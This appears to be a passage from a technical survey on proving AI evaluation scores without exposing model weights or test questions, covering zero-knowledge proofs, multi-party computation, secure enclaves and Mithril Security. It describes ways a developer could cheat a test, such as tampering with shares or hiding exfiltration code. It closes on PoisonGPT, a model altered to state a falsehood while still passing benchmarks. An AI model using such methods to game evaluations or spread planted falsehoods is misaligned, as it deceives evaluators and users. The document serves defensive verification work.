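In 2024, most general tools could still handle only small language models. The ZKML compiler, published that year, used the same underlying proof system as ezkl but arranged the constraints more efficiently. zkLLM was designed specifically for language models and ran on a GPU. According to Solberg, it proved a run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, after a one-time commitment to the model that took 986 seconds. In the test by outside researchers, the proof for the 7-billion-parameter version was only 183 kB and took 2.4 seconds to verify.

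The next year, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system for models the size of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Solberg reports that proving took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, and that the paper does not state how many tokens this covered. zkPyTorch, also from 2025, translates models written in a popular programming framework into proofs. Its developers claim 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a single processor core, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the preprint describes no experimental setup and has not been peer-reviewed. DeepProve, an open-source system, combines techniques from zkLLM and zkGPT to prove complete runs of a language model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers such systems "early-stage infrastructure" that cannot yet simply replace ordinary, fast model serving.

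The largest model whose runs have been proved so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. It is a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case 16.15 billion. Solberg describes how Anthropic proved these runs with a system called FlashProve. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, FlashProve processed 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, after a one-time step of 2,324 seconds to commit to the model. Each proof is about 18.8 MB and hides the weights. By default, it confirms only the first token after the text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but uses a looser test than checking that each token was the model's first choice.

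With Sable, Solberg proved runs of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU and cost 6.4 cents at rental prices. The proof covers every token the model wrote and where it stopped. But it is 134.8 MiB, takes about 19 seconds to verify, and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, and therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

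Liang and colleagues come closest to the test protocol in which the developer commits to a model before seeing the questions. Their proof shows how well the committed model predicts texts that the evaluator chose afterwards. The model does not write anything, so this needs only one pass over each text. They report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with proofs of 17 to 20 MiB, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these times by measuring the main operations separately, with artificial data, and adding up the results, rather than by timing complete runs.

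| System | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl (2024) | 250,000 | 1 | Ordinary processors | 2,781 s | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | Not stated | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 512 | A100 | 131 s, sum of parts | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, 16.15 billion per token | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
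| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |

Each system's developers measured these times themselves, except in the outside test of zkLLM, which used a smaller model than the one in the table. Solberg has published the code and commands for Sable, so others could repeat those measurements. Attestable, which launched in August 2026, says it has made practical zero-knowledge proofs possible. noze lists its speed as 53 to 77 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, but Attestable labels the figures alpha results.

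To compare models of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters and tokens. By this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on Qwen2.5-32B, partly because Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and because Sable doesn't do the extra work of hiding the weights. FlashProve hides the weights and is about as fast as Sable per parameter used, but with much shorter texts.

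All these speeds are for rounded models, and the rounding can affect the score. The rounded version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, compared with 83.2% for the original. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, it scored 88.0% instead of 88.6%. The two versions' most likely next token differed at 13.7% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. The loss in accuracy seems acceptable for a short multiple-choice test, but in a long answer, one different token affects everything that follows, so the proved answer may not resemble what the original model would have written.

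### The same test with current systems

With FlashProve, a developer could now prove 1,000 one-token answers from Llama 4 Maverick in 42 batches, if no question is longer than 1,024 tokens. At 223 seconds per batch, this would take 2.6 hours, compared with 32 days for nanoGPT.

For answers of 200 tokens, the time needed depends on whether the developer proves each token separately or whole answers at once. With FlashProve's default setting, the developer would need a separate proof for each token, and the test would take about 21.5 days. Sable can prove whole answers. Solberg also measured proofs that each cover four texts of 4,096 tokens, and each proof took 253 seconds. With 250 of these proofs, the developer could cover all 1,000 questions in 17.6 hours, for about $44. The same test would have taken 17.6 years with nanoGPT. The proofs would fill 58 GiB, and a verifier with one processor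 core would need almost two hours to check them. However, they would not fully hide the model.

Proving time can also be compared with the time an ordinary run takes. Solberg's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it on faster commercial-style software. Song puts the ratio for FlashProve at 71 to 93. These ratios mostly describe reading a long text. Models write more slowly than they read, so the ratio should be lower for a test with long answers. Qwen3-32B, a similar model, writes 412 tokens per second when Solberg's software handles 32 requests at once. The prover covers about 34 tokens per second for that model, so it is about 12 times slower.

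Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the proof has to cover all of it because the final answer depends on it. If each of the 1,000 answers came to 16,384 tokens, including the question and the reasoning, Sable would need 4.6 days on one GPU, at a cost of about $280. That length is also close to the limit of Solberg's hardware. A text of 32,000 tokens exceeded the GPU's 96 GB of memory before the proof had properly begun.

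Leading models can write far more than that. The flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek can produce up to 384,000 tokens in one reply, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, an article from deeplearning.ai. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of Sable's work, and this half grows with the square of the length, so a proof of 384,000 tokens would take about 32 hours on a GPU with enough memory, even for a model with only 32 billion parameters. Proving 1,000 such replies would take 3.6 years of GPU time and cost about $79,000 at the price Solberg used. The developer could divide the work among many GPUs, and most replies would be much shorter than the maximum. Proofs might also take less GPU time for models with more efficient attention, but nobody has yet published a measured proof of a reply anywhere near this long.

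## Can developer and evaluator compute the score together under encryption?

A developer that proves its own score on a secret test has to see the questions, no matter how little computing the proof takes. To keep the test double-blind, the developer and evaluator would have to compute the score together. They could do this by splitting every number between them or by computing on encrypted numbers. Researchers have run language models with up to 13 billion parameters in these ways, but with models of 7 billion or more, a single token takes from about 12 seconds to half an hour.

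### Multiplying numbers that stay secret

In *secure multi-party computation*, several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs. No party learns anything about the others' inputs beyond what the output reveals, according to the definition in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025). For an AI test, the developer's input is the model's weights, the evaluator's input is the questions and answer key, and the output is the score.

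The parties usually begin by splitting each number into random *shares*. Suppose they calculate modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. One of the developer's model weights is 7. The developer keeps a random number, 62, and sends the evaluator 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which counts as 7. The evaluator has the number 5, which encodes part of a question, and splits it into 31 for the developer and 74 for itself. Each share on its own is a random number.

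To add 7 and 5, each party adds its own two shares, and nobody has to send anything. To multiply them, the parties need some random numbers prepared in advance. A dealer, who knows neither secret, picks a = 4 and b = 3, computes c = ab = 12, and gives each party a share of all three:

| Number | Developer's share | Evaluator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w = 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Question value x = 5 | 31 | 74 |
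| a = 4 | 50 | 54 |
| b = 3 | 20 | 83 |
| c = 12 | 90 | 22 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. The developer gets 12 and 11. The evaluator gets 91 and 91.
2. They exchange these results and add them up. Both now know that w − a = 3 and x − b = 2.
3. Since wx = c + 3b + 2a + 3 · 2, each party can compute a share of the product. The developer gets 90 + 3 · 20 + 2 · 50 + 6 = 256, which counts as 56. The evaluator leaves out the final 6 and gets 22 + 3 · 83 + 2 · 54 = 379, which counts as 79.
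4. The shares add up to 56 + 79 = 135, which counts as 35, the correct product.

In a real run, the parties would keep 56 and 79 as inputs for the next operation and reveal only the final score. The numbers 3 and 2 reveal nothing as long as a and b are random, secret and used only once. But if the dealer told the evaluator that a is 4, the evaluator could add 3 and learn the weight. Both sides therefore have to trust the dealer not to help the other. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) relies on such a dealer, but notes that the two parties can also produce the random numbers themselves with a further protocol.

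*Homomorphic encryption* lets one party do the calculation alone. The evaluator encrypts its questions, the developer runs the model on the encrypted data, and the evaluator decrypts the answers. The scheme used for language models is usually CKKS. It packs many numbers into one ciphertext and calculates with them approximately (*TurboFHE*, 2026). The ciphertexts are far larger than the numbers they hide, and they allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the developer has to refresh them, which is slow. In this basic form, the evaluator sees every answer and does the grading, so the developer has to trust the evaluator's score.

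### Why language models are hard to run this way

An ordinary computer running a transformer spends most of its time on matrix multiplications. Under encryption, the non-linear functions usually take the most time, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems. Parties that use shares can multiply two whole matrices with a single exchange of messages, because they can send all the masked numbers together. An exponential, a comparison or a square root takes several exchanges. With homomorphic encryption, the developer has to approximate such functions with additions and multiplications, which quickly uses up the permitted number of multiplications.

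A model computes these functions many times. By Gupta and colleagues' count, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 evaluates its activation function 45 million times to read a text of 128 tokens. It also computes 131,072 softmaxes, each over 128 numbers.

Their system, Sigma, reduces communication with a technique called *function secret sharing*. For each use of a non-linear function, the dealer prepares two keys. Each party applies its key to the same masked input and gets a share of the output. On BERT-large (330 million parameters), an earlier system took 54.5 seconds, about 38 of them on non-linear functions. Sigma took 4.4 seconds, 2.1 of them on non-linear functions. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, non-linear functions took only about 5 of Sigma's 23 seconds, so matrix multiplications and the rounding after them presumably take up a larger share of the time as models grow.

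However, Das and colleagues put the keys for one query to this model at 255 GB, and the parties can use each key only once. Sending them over the 9.4-gigabit link in Sigma's tests would take more than three and a half minutes, which the 23 seconds do not include.

### TRUCE

Researchers at Microsoft Research India applied these methods to secret tests. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, describe a platform that offers five arrangements, depending on whom the parties trust:

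- *The developer.* The evaluator sends its questions through the API.
- *The evaluator.* It runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and the public trusts it to report the result correctly.
- *A third party.* It receives both the model and the test in readable form.
- *Secure hardware.* Both sides send encrypted files to an enclave, which also hides the model's architecture from the evaluator.
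- *Neither side, nor any machine.* The two sides compute the score jointly with EzPC, Microsoft's software for multi-party computation. Both have to know the architecture, but the weights and the questions stay secret.

A developer can ask to take any test on the platform, but the evaluator must approve the request first. The platform then issues a certificate for that one run, which the machines use to identify each other and encrypt their connection. After the run, the platform publishes the score on a leaderboard. The software is open source, and Microsoft's page for *TRUCE* dates its release to May 2024.

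Rajore and colleagues measured the last three arrangements on three language models and an image-recognition model, VGG16. The language tests were SST2, in which the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative; IndicXNLI, a reasoning test in Indian languages; and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each machine had an Nvidia H100 GPU. For the joint computation, they used Sigma on two of these machines, connected by a 24-gigabit link.

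| Model and test | Questions | Third party, per question | Enclave, per question | Joint computation, per question | Data exchanged in joint computation, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base on SST2 | 1,821 | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.3 s | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata, a Hindi model, on IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 s | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) on LAMBADA | 5,153 | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB |
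| VGG16 on ImageNet-1k | 10,000 | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.33 s | 3,167 GB |

TRUCE calls the overhead of the enclave "negligible" and that of joint computation "tractable". The enclave added about 1% to the time for Llama 2 and 18%, or a quarter of a millisecond, for the much smaller BERT-base. Joint computation made Llama 2 about 230 times slower and Airavata about 1,460 times slower. The LAMBADA test would take 17.6 hours instead of under five minutes, and the two machines would exchange almost 200 terabytes, or about 39 GB per question. Gupta and colleagues measured only 12 GB for the same model with a text of 128 tokens, and it is unclear why TRUCE's figure is so much higher.

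Even the 17.6-hour figure is optimistic. The times are averages over ten texts of 100 tokens, and they appear to leave out the keys. At 255 GB per question, the keys for the LAMBADA test would total about 1.3 million GB. The models also generated almost no text. If each further token took as long as the first, a test of 1,000 questions with 200-token answers would take 28 days. Solberg's Sable could prove a test of that size in 17.6 hours for a model more than four times as large, but that test would not be double-blind.

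A more serious weakness for a test is that Sigma assumes *semi-honest* parties, who may try to learn each other's secrets but run the agreed program faithfully. In the worked multiplication, a developer that reported 57 instead of 56 would change the result from 35 to 36 without the evaluator being able to tell, and the developer could raise its score in the same way. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 make this assumption and only four protect against parties who break the rules. One such system is Mosformer, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025). They report speeds comparable to those of semi-honest systems, but they tested it on BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current models.

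### Progress since 2024

*Puma* (2023) describes the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model under multi-party computation, at about five minutes per token. Sigma ran a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024, and Das and colleagues find that no later system has run a larger conventional model with full encryption. The two larger models in their review are a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture of experts, which uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token, and a 70-billion-parameter model that its developers only partly encrypted. By comparison, Anthropic has proved runs of a model with 400.7 billion parameters.

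Das and colleagues also estimated the overhead the published methods would add to a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes tens of milliseconds per token without encryption. Besides Sigma and Puma, they considered BumbleBee, which combines shares with homomorphic encryption, and NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption alone.

| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Data per token | Estimated time per token, 70 billion parameters |
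|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, two parties and a dealer | 23–38 s, without the keys | 12–19 GB | 115 s |
| Puma, three parties | 164 s, after the first token | 2.1 GB | 27 min |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 s | 5.6 GB | 2.3 h |
| NEXUS, one query | 28 min | Not listed | 4 h |
| NEXUS, 32 queries at once | 52 s | Not listed | 7.6 min |

The systems in the table ran on different hardware and rest on different assumptions about whom the parties trust, so the table is not a ranking. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their review and found only one pair with directly comparable results. The NEXUS figures do suggest that homomorphic encryption suits a test better than a chat, because the evaluator has all its questions ready and can send them in batches.

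Newer work has made homomorphic encryption faster for single queries. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token on a GPU for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The system stores encrypted intermediate results from earlier tokens, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, have published code that runs all 32 layers of the same model on one H100, with an input of 128 tokens. Adding GPUs doesn't always increase speed. In the tests described in *TurboFHE*, an existing system was slower on eight GPUs than on four because the connections between the GPUs were too slow.

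For multi-party computation, *FuseFSS* (2026) cuts Sigma's time for BERT-large from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds and the size of the keys for one run from 49 to 37 GB. The review *From Models to Services* (2026) concludes that cryptographic methods offer the strongest guarantees of any it covers, but that most researchers still test them only on models of about BERT's size.

### Giving outsiders something to check

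If both sides announce a score from the joint run, a journalist has only their word for it. If they disagree about the result, nobody else can tell who is right. The developer could also have entered a stronger model than the one it sells, since nothing ties its input to a published commitment.

The evaluator's input raises the same problem. Rajore and colleagues calculate that if fewer than 95% of a test's questions were good, an auditor who read 100 of them at random would have at most about a 0.6% chance of missing this. But the evaluator could show the auditor a good test and then use a bad one. Preventing this would require the evaluator to commit to the test and prove in zero knowledge that the joint run used the committed version.

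Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, developed a type of proof that fits this situation. A zk-SNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check quickly. In a *collaborative* zk-SNARK, each prover holds part of the secret, and the provers generate the proof together through a multi-party computation. The developer would contribute its weights and the evaluator its test. Together they would produce one proof that the model the developer committed to scores seven on the test the evaluator committed to. The journalist could check the proof without help from either side, and a developer that had altered its share of the score could not complete a valid proof. Under the definition in *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024), even provers who cheat and work together, up to an agreed number, learn only that the combined secrets make the statement true.

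Making a proof takes thousands of times as long as the underlying calculation. Running a program as a multi-party computation adds a similar slowdown, so doing both might take millions of times as long. Ozdemir and Boneh avoided this by choosing proof systems in which each party can do most of the work on its own shares, as in the addition of 7 and 5. Over a 3-gigabit link, two provers needed only about twice as long as one, even with protection against either of them cheating. The time doubles because they repeat the work on check values that expose tampering. With three provers, of whom at most one cheats, there was almost no slowdown, but the developer and the evaluator would have to bring in a third party.

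The largest two-party proof Ozdemir and Boneh tried, for a statement with about a million constraints, took roughly eight and a half minutes and cost three cents. With ezkl, a single token from nanoGPT took 9.4 million constraints, although the two systems count constraints slightly differently. Ozdemir and Boneh had much simpler calculations in mind, such as three banks proving a customer's net assets from about 2,900 transactions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK*, have since worked on spreading the proof-making across many servers, with protection against servers that cheat.

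The factor of two also covers only generating the proof. The proof needs every intermediate value from the model's run, and these values have to stay split between the parties, so the developer and the evaluator would first have to run the model jointly at the speeds in the tables above. They would also need a different protocol from Sigma's, which does not withstand cheating. It is still unknown whether the fast provers for large language models would work well with two parties.

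Either party can stop the proof by refusing to take part. The score is part of the public statement, so both parties have to know it before they can prove it, and a developer disappointed by the score could walk away. It would not leave knowing the test questions, though it could in the protocol where the developer commits first and then sees the test.

Even a perfect protocol reveals the score, and Ozdemir and Boneh warn that a dishonest party may learn something from the proven statement itself. If the ten questions are multiple-choice, a developer could enter a fake model that always answers "A", and the score would show how many of the correct answers are "A". More fake models would reveal more of the answer key, so the evaluator would have to limit the number of runs.

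## How does secure hardware vouch for a test result?

Joint computation is slow because the processors work only on shares or encrypted numbers. In an enclave, the chip decrypts the weights and the questions and runs the model normally, which is much faster. But neither the developer nor the evaluator can look inside to see which program is handling its secret. They depend on a report signed by the chip and a chain of checks linking that signature to the chip's manufacturer.

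### From the chip to the signed report

The two main kinds of enclave for this purpose are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Both protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a physical machine with others.

At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that AMD uses a root key to sign a key for each processor family, and the family key to sign the certificates of individual chips. An evaluator can follow these signatures back to the root and confirm that a report came from a genuine AMD chip. A cloud operator without the burned-in secrets cannot forge a valid signature. The evaluator should keep its own copy of the root certificate, since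 someone who controls the network could replace a downloaded one with a fake.

The signing key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware, its built-in software, so a chip with outdated firmware signs with a different key. Its operator therefore cannot pass it off as up to date, and the evaluator can reject versions with known flaws. Intel's chain has an extra link. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), Intel certifies a key for each machine, and a small Intel program on that machine signs the reports with another key.

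Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a new random key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The chip uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory, so the cloud operator can copy the memory but cannot read the questions in it. AMD's hardware also detects attempts by the operator's software to swap blocks of memory or restore an old copy.

The chip then *measures* the software, which means that it hashes each piece as it loads. Asad and colleagues describe how AMD's chips combine these hashes into one value. For each block of memory i,

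dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(bᵢ), aᵢ, tᵢ)

where H is the hash function, bᵢ is the content of the block, aᵢ is its address, and tᵢ stands for its type and access permissions. Since each value includes the previous one, the final value changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads two blocks in a different order. It usually covers the startup firmware, the core of the operating system and its settings. It does not cover files that the machine loads later, so the software already running has to hash those before using them. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, each layer measures the next one before handing over control.

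The report contains the final hash, the firmware version and 64 bytes that the software in the enclave can fill in. The evaluator needs two things in this space, one of which is a random number it has just sent to the enclave. Without this number, a cloud operator could run the agreed program, keep the signed report, and show it later while running a program that saves the questions.

The other is the enclave's public key, which the report includes either in full or as a hash. The enclave creates a new key pair when it starts, and the private key never leaves it. The evaluator encrypts its questions so that only the holder of the private key can read them. Otherwise, the operator could start an honest enclave and forward its genuine, up-to-date report, but connect the evaluator to a different machine that could read the questions.

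A valid signature shows only that the report came from a real chip, so the evaluator still has to check the report's contents. Most importantly, it has to compare the software's hash with the one it expects. It also has to check other entries, such as whether the enclave allows debugging, which would let the operator look inside.

### Connecting the hash to the source code

People can read a program's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version, and the chip hashes that version. If the developer compiles the program for the ten-question test, it could show the evaluator harmless source code, then compile a version with one extra line that sends the questions to its own server. The hash in the report would still match the one the developer had announced. The evaluator would know that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not whether it was built from the source code they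 had seen. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that letting one party control the build is enough to break the other parties' assurance.

A *reproducible build* solves this problem. The same source code always produces exactly the same compiled file, so the evaluator, or someone it trusts, can compile the program and compare the hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

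Making a build reproducible is often hard. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the details that make two compiled copies differ, such as the time of the build, the folder it ran in, and the order in which the computer happened to list the files. If the build signs some of its own parts, the signatures differ too. Every library the program uses must also be reproducible. The Debian project, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. In its 2023 release, 2.0% of the packages were still not reproducible, down from 6.1% in 2017.

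Hugenroth and colleagues propose compiling the program inside an enclave instead. The enclave downloads the source code, hashes it, compiles it, and has the hardware sign a statement linking the source code's hash to the compiled program's hash. In their tests, this added 42 seconds at the start and made builds about 14% longer. The evaluator has to trust the hardware for the build as well as the test, but the source code can stay private. An auditor could read it under a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator could then check that the program came from the version the auditor read.

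The chip's own firmware is closed, so nobody outside AMD or Intel can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues accept this because the parties already rely on the manufacturer's signature. They also note that the firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to attack one evaluator.

### Adding a graphics card

Large language models run on GPUs, so the protected area has to include one. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode for this, but, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), it works only together with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. The GPU joins the virtual machine in four steps:

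1. When the GPU starts, it derives a signing key. It certifies this key with an identity key that Nvidia burned into the chip.
2. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, and use it to derive keys for the data that passes between them.
3. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and hashes of its firmware.
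4. The software follows the certificates back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's published values.

The cloud operator could tap the connection between the processor and the GPU because it lies outside both chips. The processor therefore encrypts the weights and questions before sending them to a shared area of memory, and the GPU decrypts them once they arrive. The GPU keeps them unencrypted in its own memory because it could not calculate with them otherwise.

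The evaluator now has to verify two chips from different manufacturers. If the chips' reports weren't linked, a dishonest operator might be able to combine a valid processor report with one from a GPU in another machine. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report in the part of Intel's report that software can fill in, so Intel's signature covers both.

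A large model may need several GPUs. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their test machine but could use only one at a time in confidential mode. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

### Two customers in one enclave

Manufacturers designed enclaves for a single customer who does not trust the cloud operator. That customer chooses the software and has little reason to distrust it. A double-blind test has two customers, and each has reason to distrust software chosen by the other. If the developer rented the enclave and installed a program that saved all ten questions, the chip would sign the program's hash as usual, and its memory encryption would hide the questions from the cloud operator but not from the developer.

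The enclave's operating system can create the same problem even if the test program is trustworthy. If it permits remote login, an administrator could log in and change the program after the evaluator has checked the hash. In Kubernetes, a popular system for managing programs in the cloud, an administrator can enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges by using one standard command (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). To guard against this, Schambach and colleagues give the decryption keys only to the application, after a separate check of its hash, and prevent the operating system from copying the application's memory. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen.

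An enclave can protect two customers from each other only if both approve its software. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports whose is larger, and deletes everything. Both check the signed hash before they send their balances. The millionaire who rented the enclave has no special power over it except to switch it off.

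### The rule for hidden code

The millionaires can read the whole program, but a developer and an evaluator may each want to keep some of their code private. The code that runs a model reveals its architecture, which may be a trade secret, and the evaluator's grading code may reveal what the test looks for. But if either side approves code it cannot read, that code could copy that side's secrets out of the enclave.

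As a compromise, Trask and colleagues suggest letting each party black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list excludes every function that sends data over the network or writes it where it could later leave the enclave. This is possible because even secret code consists mostly of calls to ordinary functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, which anyone can look up in an open-source library.

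For the ten-question test, the developer might show the evaluator the code that loads a question, passes it to the model and stores the answer, but hide the sequence of multiplications and other operations inside the model. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden section uses only permitted functions, and the enclave reports this to the evaluator. The evaluator learns that the hidden code cannot open a network connection, without learning how the model works. The same check lets the evaluator hide part of its grading code from the developer.

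The visible code also has to limit what the enclave releases. If the developer received the model's answers, the hidden code could copy the questions into them. If the enclave releases only a whole-number score from zero to ten, there are eleven possible values, so one run can reveal at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of information, less than a single random letter of the alphabet. The visible code must also keep the answer key away from the hidden part of the model. Otherwise, the model could look up the answers without breaking the rule.

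Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a design that avoids hidden code. The enclave runs a general-purpose program that everyone can read, and the developer supplies the architecture as encrypted data along with the weights. The architecture can then use only the program's operations, which has a similar effect to an agreed list. With either method, the developer must express its model in approved operations, which can take a lot of work if the model depends on the company's own specialised code. In the 2026 pilot, Google did not manage this for all of its code.

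### The ten-question test in an enclave

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe a system that produces signed records of operations on language models, including evaluations. They built it with an Intel TDX processor and an H100. Combined with the procedure from Trask and colleagues, the ten-question test could go as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, c_W, and the evaluator publishes a commitment to its test, c_D. They agree on a program for the enclave, and each of them compiles it to find out which hash to expect.
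2. One of them rents a machine with a confidential processor and GPU and starts the program. The processor creates a memory key and hashes the software as it loads. The program creates its own pair of keys and checks the GPU.
3. Each side sends the enclave a random number and receives a signed report. It checks the certificates, the random number, the enclave's public key, the GPU's report and the hash of the software.
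4. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions and answer key. Each also sends the random number from its commitment, and any code it wants to add. Only the enclave can decrypt these files.
5. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code and confirms that the hidden parts follow the rule. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The program recomputes c_W and c_D from the files it received. It then runs the model on the ten questions and compares the answers with the key. Seven are correct.
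7. The program puts together a record of the test, and the processor signs it.
8. The score and the signed record leave the enclave. The machine shuts down and destroys the memory key.

For an evaluation, Chantasantitam and colleagues include hashes of the model, the test, the score and the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens for the model. In the ten-question test, the commitments can take the place of the first two hashes:

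R = (evaluation, random number, c_W, H(tokenizer), c_D, H(7), GPU report)

This list does not fit into the 64 bytes available in the processor's report, but its hash does. Asad and colleagues describe including a hash as the standard way to attach a longer document. The chip's signature then covers both the hash of the program and the hash of R, so nobody can replace the seven with an eight, or swap the test for an easier one, without invalidating the signature.

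A journalist who receives R and the signed report can check them even though the enclave no longer exists. They compare c_W and c_D with the published commitments, hash the number seven, and trace the signature back to Intel. They also need the program's expected hash, which they can get by compiling the program or from someone they trust. The journalist can't use the random number to date the test, because only the evaluator, who chose it, knows when it was chosen.

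A much larger test might not fit into the enclave's protected memory. If the program hashed the file on disk first and read the questions later, the cloud operator could change a question in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each entry when the program reads it. For entries e₁, e₂, … they multiply the results:

M = h(e₁, 1) · h(e₂, 2) · h(e₃, 3) · …

The function h turns each entry and its position into a number, and the program multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime. The program can read the entries in any order and still get the same M, but M changes if the operator alters an entry or swaps two.

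### What the signature proves

If all the checks succeed, the journalist knows that a genuine chip with a particular firmware version started a particular program, and that software in this enclave reported a score of seven for the committed model and test. Whether the score is correct depends on the program. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies software but does not show that it behaves well. If the grading code mistakenly counted blank answers as correct, the chip would still sign the inflated score.

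The hash also describes the software as it was when it loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could exploit a bug in the way an enclave reads its input. In a double-blind test, both sides supply input, so a developer could perhaps build a weights file that takes over the program when the program opens it. The report would still show the hash of the original program.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the calculation was done correctly, whatever computer the prover used. An enclave's signature shows which program ran, and people infer from this that the calculation was correct. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key, as researchers have done with one generation of AMD processors, could sign any score for any model without running a test.

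For the evaluator, the most important check is verifying the report in step 3 before sending any questions. Otherwise, the questions may go to a machine with no protection. The signed record at the end helps convince outsiders of the score, but it cannot undo a leak, and a valid record from a later run would not reveal that the questions had been exposed.

The signature also covers only one run, and the operator can switch off the machine or withhold the report. So, as with zero-knowledge proofs, outsiders may see only the tests that went well, unless the evaluator lists the runs that have no published score.

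## What did Mithril Security propose, and what did it build?

In 2024, the French start-up Mithril Security proposed running double-blind evaluations of AI models inside an enclave. It had already built separate tools to hide users' data from a model's operator, protect weights on a customer's machine, and record how a developer had trained a model. It planned to combine two of these tools into a system for these evaluations, but that system has no known release and no published measurements.

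The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025) names Raphaël Millet, Daniel Huynh and Mehdi Bessaa as Mithril Security's founders. They started the company in Paris, in 2021 by its own account. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that the company raised €1.2 million. Apart from one audit, most of the technical information about Mithril's products comes from the company or its partners.

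### PoisonGPT

The company attracted attention in 2023 with a demonstration called PoisonGPT. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it falsely named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the Moon. They report that the altered model performed as well as the original on other tasks and that standard benchmarks did not expose the change.

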